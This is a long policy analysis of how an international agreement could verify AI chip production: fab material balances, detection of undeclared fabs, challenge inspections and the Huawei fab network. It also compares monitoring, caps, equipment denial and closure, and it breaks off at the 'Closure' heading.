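A material balance requires the numbers that chipmakers guard most closely. A competitor could learn from yields how well a process works, and from wafer starts by customer what Apple or Nvidia plans to sell. The order of the steps and the machine settings could help a rival copy the process. Sharing this information also creates a security risk, because the knowledge China would need to check TSMC could help SMIC make better accelerators. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a tradeoff between transparency and security.

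The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects working commercial plants, which is an encouraging precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe how its inspectors tour a plant, agree on a plan, and then examine the site and its records, with closer scrutiny for more dangerous chemicals. A chip inspectorate could limit routine visits to the wafer store, the mask store, the scrap room and the exits, so most inspectors wouldn't need to see machine settings.

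For chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share data that keep the sensitive parts private. The fab could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its records each day without handing over the records. Inspectors could later pick some wafers at random, ask for their full history and check it against the fingerprint. The owner couldn't rewrite the history after learning which wafers the inspectors had picked. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry association SEMI, describes similar digital signatures and fingerprints that link a chip's design files and manufacturing data to the finished silicon.

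Cryptography can prove that nobody changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with. If the owner enters a good die as a reject, the record's cryptographic fingerprint will match the false entry, so inspectors would still have to count and retest real dies. A sealed computer could calculate the balance and report only whether it was within the permitted error. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and if it reported a discrepancy, the fab would have to open its books or leave the suspicion unresolved. People could also leak secrets, since an engineer who has spent a year inside TSMC's fabs will remember what was there. Barring engineers from later working for a competitor would reduce that risk, but a government that had sent them might not enforce the ban.

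### An idle fab

Inspectors would have a much easier job if a fab had to stop production altogether. They would need only evidence that no wafers were moving, not the fab's yields or its customers' designs. A fab that had been starting 100,000 wafers a month, with 80 exposures per wafer, would have about 80 lithography machines. Inspectors could put a tamper-evident seal on each machine, lock away the masks, and leave cameras at the wafer store and the doors.

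An advanced wafer spends at least 14 weeks on the line, so monthly surprise visits would give inspectors three chances to find unfinished wafers before the first batch was complete. The owner could hide the wafers if warned of a visit, but the broken seals would remain.

Deliveries of blank wafers, photoresist and process gases are better evidence of whether a fab is making chips than electricity use alone, because an idle fab has little use for them. An owner who hopes to restart will probably keep the air filters, pumps and temperature controls running to protect the machines, so the idle fab will still draw a lot of power.

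A ban on new AI chips would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on their number, but only at fabs that closed completely. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that even under a ban, inspectors would have to check that each fab had shut down or was making only other kinds of chips. Inspectors would still have to examine the masks and dies at a fab that went on making phone processors.

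## How an undeclared factory could be found

Material balances and gate checks only work at fabs that inspectors know about. To find an undeclared fab, inspectors would have to notice what it buys, what it consumes or who works there. A commercial-sized fab would be hard to overlook, but a line that starts about 1,000 wafers a month would be easier to miss. At 7 nm, such a line could within a year make the accelerators for a six-month frontier training run, if it had enough high-bandwidth memory.

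TSMC's totals give a rough idea of how visible such a line would be. In 2023 the company shipped about 12 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers, so the small line would be a thousandth of its size. It used roughly 25 billion kWh of electricity and 100 million cubic metres of water that year, and employed about 76,000 people. A thousandth of each is probably too low for the small line, because TSMC's average includes older chips that take fewer steps, and because a small fab has to run a whole clean room for a few wafers. The table therefore allows for up to three times that share of electricity and water, though the multiple is a guess.

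| Sign | At 1,000 wafers a month | Who could notice | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment orders | $600 million or more | Toolmakers, customs, banks | Expansion of a declared fab |
| Construction | About 2,000 m² of clean room | Satellites, builders | Drug, display and battery plants |
| Recruitment | A few hundred people | Former employers and colleagues | Any chip start-up |
| Electricity | 3 to 9 MW | Grid operator, thermal satellites | Hospitals, cold stores, small data centres |
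| Water | 300 to 800 m³ a day | Water company | Hospitals, food plants |
| Photoresist | About 100 litres a month | Its few makers | Research laboratories, declared fabs |
| Servicing | One or more lithography machines | Toolmakers, parts suppliers | Machines at declared fabs |
| Fluorinated gases | Probably under a tonne a year | Air sampling near the site | Display plants, aluminium smelters |
| Chips in use | Up to 6,000 H100-equivalents a month | Anyone who obtains one | Chips from declared fabs or old stock |

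### Ordering, building and hiring

The earliest sign of an undeclared factory is the purchase of chipmaking machines. In 2020 TSMC budgeted $12 billion for a 5 nm fab in Arizona with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, or $600 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. A very small fab would cost more per wafer of capacity because it would still need at least one of every machine.

Large purchases can show up even in public statistics. The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* quotes the economist Sander Tordoir, who says ASML's machines cost tens of millions of euros each, so large Chinese purchases can drive the total for Dutch exports to China. But a line making 1,000 wafers a month can run with a single advanced scanner, and one more would not have stood out among the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese companies bought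 from ASML in 2024.

Inspectors would learn more by auditing the supplier, because any machine in its sales records without a matching declared fab would be a lead. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later, so inspectors would also have to visit the declared fabs repeatedly to check that the machines were still there. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records and bank reports of unusual payments as well. For the customs records, their model is Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A buyer can use shell companies to hide its identity from a bank, but the supplier still needs an address to deliver the machine to.

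Satellites are good at detecting the construction of a large fab. Commercial images can show details less than a metre across, including the gas tanks, water-treatment plant and electrical substation that surround a big fab. TSMC planned more than 160,000 m² of clean room for the first three phases of its Fab 18 in Tainan, which were to make over a million wafers a year. At that ratio, 1,000 wafers a month need about 1,900 m², roughly a quarter of a football pitch. A line that size could go into an existing industrial building and show few signs in satellite images. If somebody suspected a particular site, analysts could still use archived images to see when equipment appeared outside it.

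TSMC has about 76 employees for every 1,000 wafers a month. A separate fab would probably need a few hundred, since each kind of machine needs its own specialists and the line runs day and night. Engineers with 7 nm experience come from only a few companies, so their colleagues might notice if several left for an unknown employer. However, engineers also leave for ordinary start-ups, and only some of the fab's recruits would know what it was really making.

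### Power, water, chemicals and servicing

Once the fab is running, it draws 3 to 9 megawatts, with little change between day and night. This pattern distinguishes the fab from many other factories, but not from a cold store or a data centre. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a data centre's computing from its electricity use. Electricity use is a less direct measure of a fab's output, because even an idle fab draws a lot of power.

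Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which infrared satellites might detect. Small sites are harder to detect. In the free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites, each pixel is 100 m across, so a 2,000 m² clean room would fill only a fifth of one. Military and some commercial sensors can resolve finer detail, but even a perfect thermal image would show only that a building gives off heat, as many ordinary industrial buildings do.

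The small line's water use would be no more distinctive, at 300 to 800 cubic metres a day, which is within the range of a large hospital or a food plant, and less if it recycled. A fab needs extremely pure water, so an order for an ultrapure-water plant would be better evidence than water use. Drug makers buy similar equipment, though usually to a different specification.

Photoresist seems the best chemical sign. With 80 exposures per wafer and 1 to 2 ml of resist per exposure, the line would use 80 to 160 litres a month. That would fit in a van, so customs officers are unlikely to notice it, but the few companies that make photoresist know their customers. The resist usually keeps for only six months to a year, which makes it hard to stockpile before an agreement begins. An auditor could ask each maker for its sales records and check them against the declared fabs. A declared fab could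 still order a little extra and pass it on, so inspectors would have to look for this in the fab's accounts.

Bulk gases are much less useful. A very large fab can use tens of thousands of cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, but the small line would need hundreds, about as much as many food and metalworking plants use.

A fab also needs its toolmakers after delivery. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, ASML monitors its EUV machines online, and its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. A hidden fab with older DUV machines would be harder to notice this way, but it would still wear out parts. Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan make almost all the lasers in advanced DUV machines. The lasers' discharge chambers need replacing after tens of billions of pulses. If a declared fab had ten lasers but ordered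 chambers for 12, inspectors should ask where the other two were. These orders would become a less reliable sign as Chinese companies learned to make the parts themselves.

### Emissions and finished chips

Fabs etch wafers and clean machines with fluorinated gases, some of which trap thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The fabs destroy most of the gas and release the rest. TSMC directly emits greenhouse gases equivalent to around 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and fluorinated gases account for much of that. A fab that emitted a thousandth as much would release the equivalent of 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is about 0.3 tonnes of actual gas if all of it were carbon tetrafluoride.

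That is far too little to detect from another country. In 2019, atmospheric scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace illegal emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, to eastern China, but those emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year, more than 20,000 times as much. Sampling the air beside a suspected building is more realistic. However, solar-cell and display factories use some of the same gases, and aluminium smelters also release carbon tetrafluoride, so a positive result would not be enough to identify a fab. Fluoride in waste water is ambiguous for the same reason.

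The last sign is the chips themselves. An expert who cuts one open can often tell which company's process made it. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) describes how TechInsights traced the Kirin 9030 processor in a new Huawei phone to an improved version of SMIC's process. TechInsights could get the phone because Huawei sold it openly. A covert project would send its accelerators straight to a hidden data centre, and an investigator would need a spy or a defector to obtain one. Even then, the investigator would learn which process made the chip but not where it was made, since a line that copied SMIC's process could be anywhere. The fab would also have been running for at least six months by that point.

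### People who talk

All of these signs depend on somebody looking in the right place, but an employee already knows where the fab is. Wasil and colleagues recommend paying and protecting whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Governments would need a separate fund for chip cases, since exposing a hidden fab might not produce a fine to share. The informant would probably also need to move to another country.

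The chance of a tip depends heavily on how many people know. If each of 300 employees had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the fab in a given year, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26 percent.

If each of 3,000 employees independently had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the factory, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95 percent. But the 0.1 percent is invented, and employees of a secret state project don't decide independently, because the state chooses loyal people and watches them all. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

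Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular face-to-face interviews, because a government might block its employees from contacting inspectors. Interviews are harder to arrange at an undeclared fab, because inspectors can't identify its staff. Inspectors could instead interview engineers at declared fabs and toolmakers, who might know where former colleagues had gone. People familiar with China's secret EUV prototype revealed it to Reuters, but only about six years after the project began.

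National intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted messages and spies. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it hard to check what an agency tells them, which is a drawback for a monitoring body. An agency may also refuse to say where a tip came from.

### Challenge inspections

A tip about an undeclared factory is of little use if inspectors cannot enter the site. The most relevant precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop a frivolous demand, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority.

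The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits. Once they're inside, the state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they see, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

Five days would be long enough to remove wafers, masks and records from a fab. Removing the production machines would be much harder, since they are heavy, delicate and connected to pipes for gas, water and exhaust. Iraq moved its calutron magnets out of a military camp in three days, but even if a fab's machines could be moved that fast, the clean room's filters, reinforced floors and pipes would remain. A challenge inspection would therefore be a good way to establish whether a building held a fab, but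 a much worse way to establish what the fab had made. If an agreement required every advanced fab to register, proof that an unregistered one existed would be enough to show a violation.

Nobody knows how well the procedure works, because no member has ever invoked it. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another, may reveal how it learned about the site, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The accused government may also retaliate by demanding an inspection. A chip agreement could make inspections easier to request by allowing each side a fixed number a year without stating a reason. According to Wasil and colleagues, New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, although only at declared sites.

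Inspectors would also need to know fairly precisely where the factory is. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't yet in force, would allow them to search an area of up to 1,000 km². That is useful for investigating a suspected nuclear explosion in a desert, but in Shenzhen, where many of the fabs linked to Huawei are, it would cover about half the city.

### How the chances combine

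Inspectors wouldn't have to rely on any one of these methods. If each of *n* channels independently has a chance *p* of exposing the fab in a year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If supplier audits, satellites and human sources each had a 30 percent chance per year of detecting an undeclared factory, the chance that at least one of them would detect it would be 66 percent after one year, 88 percent after two and 96 percent after three. A state might need about three years to build the factory and start production, so on these numbers it would probably be detected before then.

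The 30 percent figure is illustrative. There seems to be no published estimate of the chance of detecting a hidden fab. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each detection method but attach no probabilities to them. MIRI is optimistic that governments could locate "effectively all newly produced chips" once monitoring is in place, and guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection. That range includes chips hidden before the agreement and repurposed gaming cards as well as covert production, so it isn't a detection rate for fabs. Tests of how well software finds data centres in satellite images don't give a rate for fabs either, because fabs have different buildings, cooling and suppliers.

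The formula also assumes that the channels fail independently, which is very unlikely. A state that can hide a fab from satellites by putting it inside an existing factory has also hidden its electricity use and perhaps its deliveries. Suppose that 40 percent of hidden fabs are of this kind and no channel can detect them, while each channel has a 50 percent chance a year against the rest. Each channel still has a 30 percent chance on average. But the combined chance over three years falls to

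0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁹) = 60 percent,

and further years can't raise it above that. Adding a fourth channel with the same blind spot would hardly help. Inspectors would do better to add one that works differently, such as access to the buildings that the other channels can't see into.

Failures can also repeat from year to year. If a supplier's records omit a machine in the first year, auditors who read the same records in the second year will miss it again. If every channel that missed the fab in the first year kept missing it, the chance of detection would stay at 66 percent for as long as the fab ran.

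False alarms limit how sensitive inspectors can make each channel. Suppose one hidden fab stands among 1,000 industrial buildings of similar size, and a certain sign appears at 80 percent of fabs and 5 percent of other buildings. About 51 buildings would show the sign, and at most one would be the fab. If inspectors required three such signs, and the signs were independent, a building with all three would have an 80 percent chance of being the fab. However, the fab would show all three only about half the time. Wasil and colleagues argue for combining imperfect methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. To do that, inspectors would have to follow up some sites with only one or two signs and accept that many would be ordinary factories.

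### What outsiders learned about Huawei's fabs

The closest real test is the network of Chinese fabs that Huawei is thought to control. Huawei had a reason to hide its role because it is on the US Entity List.

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building fabs under other companies' names. TRT World's *China's Huawei building 'secret network for chips', trade group claims* reports that, according to the association, Huawei had bought at least two plants and was building three others. The association believed Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists the companies and what each fab was supposed to make, including memory for cars and 28 nm processors.

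Others added details from public information. In October 2024, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the US Commerce Department about three of the companies, PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. They cited Chinese news reports that called all three pillars of Shenzhen's chip programme, and said a city investment company was believed to ultimately run Pengxinxu. The same month, Patel and colleagues published a partial family tree of the companies and satellite images of their sites. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

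A 2025 Financial Times investigation identified Huawei as the main force behind three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. Reporters spoke to people familiar with the sites, visited the area and obtained satellite images of buildings in the same distinctive style. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says construction began in 2022 and describes images from 2022 and April 2025 that show the complex appearing.

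Encouragingly, a trade association and some reporters identified much of the network within one to three years of the start of construction, even though they had no right to enter any of the sites. Orders, ownership records, satellite images and insiders all pointed to the same places.

The Guanlan fabs were easier to find than a small hidden fab would be for inspectors. The buildings are huge, and nobody hid them. The companies had names and published addresses, and they bought billions of dollars of equipment from foreign suppliers, but they concealed Huawei's involvement. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the network's tool purchases at more than $9 billion, but says only that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and operates the fabs.

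Outsiders also had trouble establishing how many fabs there were and what they made, both of which a monitoring body would need to know. The association's 2023 presentation named five fabs, while Korean media counted 11 at seven companies in 2025, as DIGITIMES reports. Some of the difference may be new construction, and some may be fabs that the earlier count missed. Descriptions of what PXW makes also differ, and satellite images can't show which is right. In 2023 Tom's Hardware, relaying the presentation, described PXW's fab as a specialist in image sensors and radio chips. A year later Patel and colleagues called PXW a producer of advanced logic, the category that includes AI processors.

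The case can't supply a detection rate either. Analysts know about the fabs they found, but not about any they missed.

### The suspected EUV machine in China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives that the US government believed one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China. ASML denied ever having shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component specially designed for one. It argued that nobody could move a 180-tonne machine unnoticed, or keep it running without ASML's service (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

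An internal ASML presentation listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The Economist reports that ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of all 340. That total is consistent with ASML's yearly sales.

American officials gave no public evidence. They told Bloomberg they had indications that ASML wasn't acting in good faith, but declined to show them because the information was sensitive. People briefed on the claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch foreign ministry said it strictly enforced its licensing rules (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US concern*). In July the Dutch trade minister said his government wasn't investigating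 the allegation. No finding confirming or refuting it seems to have become public since.

A complete EUV machine is very unlikely to be in China. Getting one there would take a false entry in ASML's records, a secret shipment in dozens of containers and a customer willing to run the machine without ASML's help. But some of the experts who spoke to The Economist think EUV-related components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, and the Shenzhen prototype already contains parts from older ASML machines. ASML's count of whole machines wouldn't reveal such transfers of parts.

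The dispute also shows how a tip can go unresolved. Washington wouldn't support its accusation in public, and no independent body had publicly checked ASML's list. Gore-Langton, quoting Bloomberg, says the company was left to prove a negative. An inspectorate could have visited the few dozen sites that hold the machines, read the serial numbers on all 314, and asked what had happened to the parts of the other 26. If every machine was there, only the question of components would remain. Without an inspectorate, a government that distrusts ASML has no particular reason to believe its list.

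### The hardest fabs to find

A hidden production line inside a legitimate fab complex would be nearly invisible from outside. At TSMC's average power use per wafer, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month uses about 280 megawatts. Another 1,000 wafers a month would add roughly 3 megawatts, well within the site's ordinary variation. The line's water and gas use, emissions and staff would be similarly hard to notice. The complex may already be on the inspectors' list and have a good reason to buy every machine and chemical the hidden line needs.

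An undeclared factory could be hidden beside a declared one. Patel and colleagues found pairs of restricted and unrestricted neighbours in Shenzhen, and one pair would suit this arrangement. Pengjin, the unrestricted neighbour, was building a clean room across the street from PXW. It is a start-up that says it will make chips from gallium nitride, a material used in power electronics. Nothing shows that the two shared machines, but to be sure, inspectors would need access to both buildings and would have to follow any pipes, cables and wafer tracks between them. Remote sensing is almost useless in this case, and routine inspection of the declared fab offers the best chance of finding the undeclared one.

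Suppliers would find it hard to notice a small line of older machines. It needs no EUV machine and perhaps no new orders, since China already has several hundred immersion DUV machines. Inspectors could use ASML's and Nikon's past sales records to try to find every machine sold. If one were missing, they would know that a hidden line might exist, but not where. Owners would say they had scrapped some of the missing machines or taken them apart for spares, so inspectors would want to see the remains. Machines made in China would not appear in foreign sales records.

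An undeclared factory would have to buy photoresist, replacement parts, and the memory and packaging needed to turn its dies into accelerators. Tracking those purchases is a better way to find it than studying satellite images. If the state supplied all these goods and services itself, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers.

A fab built before the agreement is also hard to find because its owner has already ordered the machines, put up the building and hired the engineers, so nothing new happens for inspectors to notice. In the illustration of three channels with a 30 percent chance each, if only one still works, the chance of finding the fab within three years drops from 96 to 66 percent, before any allowance for blind spots. A state that expected an agreement could build such a fab on purpose.

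Old records would restore some of the lost chance of detection. Satellite companies keep images that go back years, as the two pictures of Guanlan show, and analysts could search them for clean-room construction after choosing which sites to examine. Toolmakers keep delivery and service records, and photoresist makers keep sales records. Governments could require these companies to preserve the records now, without waiting for a treaty. Inspectors could then ask every member to account for the machines delivered to its territory in the previous ten or fifteen years, including any that their owners say no longer exist.

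## What to do with the factories: monitor, cap, deny equipment or close

Inspectors could count what a fab makes and search for fabs that nobody declared, but governments would first have to decide what the fabs may make. The main proposals fall into four groups:

1. Monitored production: fabs keep making accelerators, and inspectors track every one.
2. Capped production: inspectors track every accelerator, and fabs may add only a fixed amount of computing power each year.
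3. Denial of equipment: governments stop their companies from selling a rival the machines, parts and servicing its fabs need.
4. Closure: governments shut the fabs that make accelerators and dismantle the machines.

Governments already practise denial, which doesn't need the rival's consent. Monitoring, caps and closure would all need an agreement.

### Monitored production under Article VI

Article VI of MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty would let accelerator production continue as long as a technical body could track the output, from the making of the processor die and the HBM to the finished accelerator's installation in a declared data centre. Inspectors would also monitor key inputs such as EUV machines to prevent anyone from setting up a second supply chain outside the treaty.

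If the technical body decided that it couldn't track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. It could go on making other chips, and presumably return to accelerators once inspectors had a method that worked. Owners would have a good reason to cooperate, because a plant that obstructed inspectors would lose its accelerator business. But inspectors find it harder to account for dies when yields are low and change quickly, so they would have more trouble at SMIC than at a mature TSMC line. China could reasonably worry that a neutral-sounding rule would halt its accelerator production first.

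The article is stricter about sales of chipmaking machines than about sales of chips because, as Scher and colleagues explain, the machines last much longer. As a rough comparison, one immersion DUV scanner in a complete 7 nm fab, with enough memory available, could help make about 90,000 H100-equivalents a year. If a state bought 90,000 H100s instead, most might be worn out in five years, but the scanner could still be running in thirty.

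Machine sales would need the executive council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could veto a sale to the other's fabs or to TSMC's. If they used the veto freely, the draft would also limit the growth of chip factories. Chinese fabs that bought from Chinese toolmakers might escape this limit if the final text didn't cover domestic sales.

The case for monitoring is that people could keep the benefits of existing AI and even get more hardware to run it on. Scher and colleagues want to stop the training of more capable models while leaving current ones in use, and they think tracking accelerators would have little effect on other chips. Members would also have a reason to stay, because they could make and own accelerators without other states intervening, while non-members could at most rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad.

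Scher and colleagues raise the main objection to their own draft treaty, which is that keeping both the chips and the factories also keeps breakout time short. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce the rules, would stop a breakout in time, but they admit that the draft may not strike the best balance between safety and political appeal. Their answer depends heavily on enforcement, because inspectors can't make a breakout take longer, even if they raise the alarm on its first day.

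### Growth under joint tracking: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, uses monitored production for a different purpose. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly, and all AI research is public. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in the post announcing the scenario that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

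The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to make sure they did. Astral Codex Ten calls this part easy, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The project thinks the technology to monitor the data centres would take one or two years to prepare.

Unlike MIRI, the AI Futures Project wants computing power to grow. Its scenario slows improvement in algorithms and gets most of its progress from more hardware. A covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a building full of accelerators, so progress through hardware leaves it further behind. The other argument for growth is that agreements don't last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with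 Iran barely lasted two years. On this view, a pause that goes on too long will collapse before anyone has used the time.

Plan A estimates, in a supplement on covert projects, that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, missing 1.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracing to miss about 5 percent. Governments should do better than that because they could demand customer records that outside researchers can't get. But the difference matters, because missing 5 percent would leave more than three times as many chips hidden.

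The size of the scenario's hidden project gives another check. If its 500,000 H100-equivalents are 1.5 percent of China's stock, China would have about 33 million when the deal began. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so its stock would have to double every year for four years. That growth is possible, so the two numbers are at least consistent. If governments found only 95 percent of the 33 million, the hidden project would have about 1.7 million and might need less time than the decade or more that Plan A allows it. *Additional research for plan a* acknowledges that the project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

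The main objection to Plan A is Forethought's warning about accumulated hardware. After the scenario's first hundredfold increase in computing power, a state that seized the data centres on its territory could finish a given training run about a hundred times faster than before.

### Capped production

A cap would keep the tracking and stop the growth. Nobody seems to have published a detailed design. The closest proposals are Forethought's suggestion of banning new fabs and any growth in computing power, and the forum comment that favoured tight limits on computing supply over limits on algorithms. The basic rule is simple, though. To keep the stock constant, governments would allow

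new computing power per year = existing stock / working life in years

With 20 million accelerators that last five years each, that is 4 million a year. For a state that breaks out by taking over its own declared data centres,

breakout time = computing the forbidden run needs / computing power the state holds

If new chips only replace old ones, the state's computing power stays the same, and so does the breakout time. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the size of a plausible frontier run in late 2026, would occupy 3.2 million H100s for a year, by the arithmetic used earlier. A state with 5 million could finish it in just under eight months, ignoring the difficulty of linking so many chips. Under a cap, the run would still take that long ten years later if training methods hadn't improved.

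The cap would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. If each new accelerator were three times as fast as the one it replaced, a chip-for-chip rule would triple total computing power in five years. A fixed annual quota would also let the total grow at first, because companies bought most of their chips recently and few are likely to fail soon. An exchange rule would avoid both problems by letting a plant release new accelerators only after inspectors had certified the destruction of old ones with the same total computing power. Owners would still benefit because newer chips use less electricity for the same work.

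The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 applied a similar rule to battleships. It limited each country's total tonnage and let countries replace a battleship once it was twenty years old. Building largely stopped for more than a decade. But the treaty gave Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and Japan came to resent the ratio and left the system in 1936. An accelerator cap would lead to a similar argument. If every country could replace only the chips it already had, the United States would permanently keep a very large lead over China. Equal shares would mean either that American companies give up most of their chips or that China builds up to the American level, which would shorten China's breakout time.

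Better algorithms are a harder problem for a cap. If the computing needed for the 10²⁹ run fell threefold each year, the state would need less than three months after one year and under a month after two. To hold breakout time steady, governments would have to cut the stock of chips by two thirds every year. Stopping production completely would shrink it by only about a fifth a year, so governments would also have to destroy working chips or restrict research.

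A cap would also leave a lot of factory capacity idle or making other things. At about 30 accelerators per wafer, making 4 million H100-class accelerators a year takes about 11,000 wafer starts a month, roughly what Intel's Fab 52 can start in a week. A state that left the agreement could switch its spare fabs to accelerators and get the first extra ones after about six months. That is too late to help much with an eight-month run, but it would matter in a longer contest. A lasting cap would therefore have to limit fabs and their machines as well as what they make.

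A cap would add to the temptation to cheat, because scarcity would make an unreported accelerator worth far more than it is now. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that AI companies already wanted to expand faster than chipmakers could supply them, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure.

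### Denial of equipment

The case for denying equipment is that a country with worse machines makes worse chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP blames China's weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and lagging models on its weakness in chipmaking equipment, and argues that the United States has not fully used this advantage. Denying equipment could also make a one-sided pause less risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If denial stretched that to two years, American companies could be more careful without having to trust China.

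Governments introduced the current controls in stages. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports by its own toolmakers and imposed its servicing ban. Japan began controlling exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and that September the Netherlands started requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to some equipment made abroad but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

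The House committee found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite these rules, and that gaps in the rules on servicing and post-sale checks let Chinese fabs keep restricted machines running. A bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, is intended to close such gaps. According to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the US government would have 150 days to judge whether allies had adopted comparable controls on equipment and servicing. If they hadn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) adds that the bill could stop ASML from supplying parts and maintenance for machines it has already delivered.

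The MATCH Act was not law as of December 4, 2026, but it was close to a vote as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export-control measures to that bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed tighter chip restrictions for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last needed to attach three bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act appears to be another, because the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in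 November that its link to the defence bill had made it much more likely to pass soon. The final text could still change.

Sjoerdsma wants Congress to remove the MATCH Act from the defence bill and is asking other European governments for support. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," he told parliament. The Dutch government also thinks the bill would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). 凤凰网 puts China's share of ASML's sales this year at about 20 percent.

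Even if denying China equipment works as intended, it is as useful for winning an AI race as for stopping one, because it doesn't verify that anyone is holding back. It reduces the number of accelerators China can make, but American officials learn little from it about what Chinese developers do with the ones they have. China learns nothing about restraint in the United States, where companies can buy as many accelerators as the fabs can supply.

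Denying China chipmaking equipment could help a later agreement. If China has fewer advanced machines when talks begin, inspectors will have fewer to find, and the United States could offer machines and servicing in exchange for access to Chinese fabs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly exchanged sanctions relief for nuclear limits and inspections. But China would need to believe that the relief would last, and the United States left the Iran deal after three years.

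Denying equipment could also make an agreement harder to verify. ASML's engineers visit Chinese fabs to maintain its machines, so they and their service records are among the few outside sources of information about those fabs. The MATCH Act could end the visits. Denial would give China more reason to rely on its own toolmakers and keep them secret, and ASML argues that strict denial would speed up those toolmakers' work. Controls on whole machines also don't stop the movement of people and used parts. A China watcher cited by Semafor suggested that the Shenzhen EUV prototype was a massive security failure by the Dutch authorities.

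Before an agreement, the most useful way to deny equipment would probably be to block new advanced machines but let monitored servicing continue. That would slow the growth of Chinese capacity while foreign engineers still knew which machines were running. It would also let fabs keep making chips whose production the MATCH Act's supporters want to stop.

### Closure

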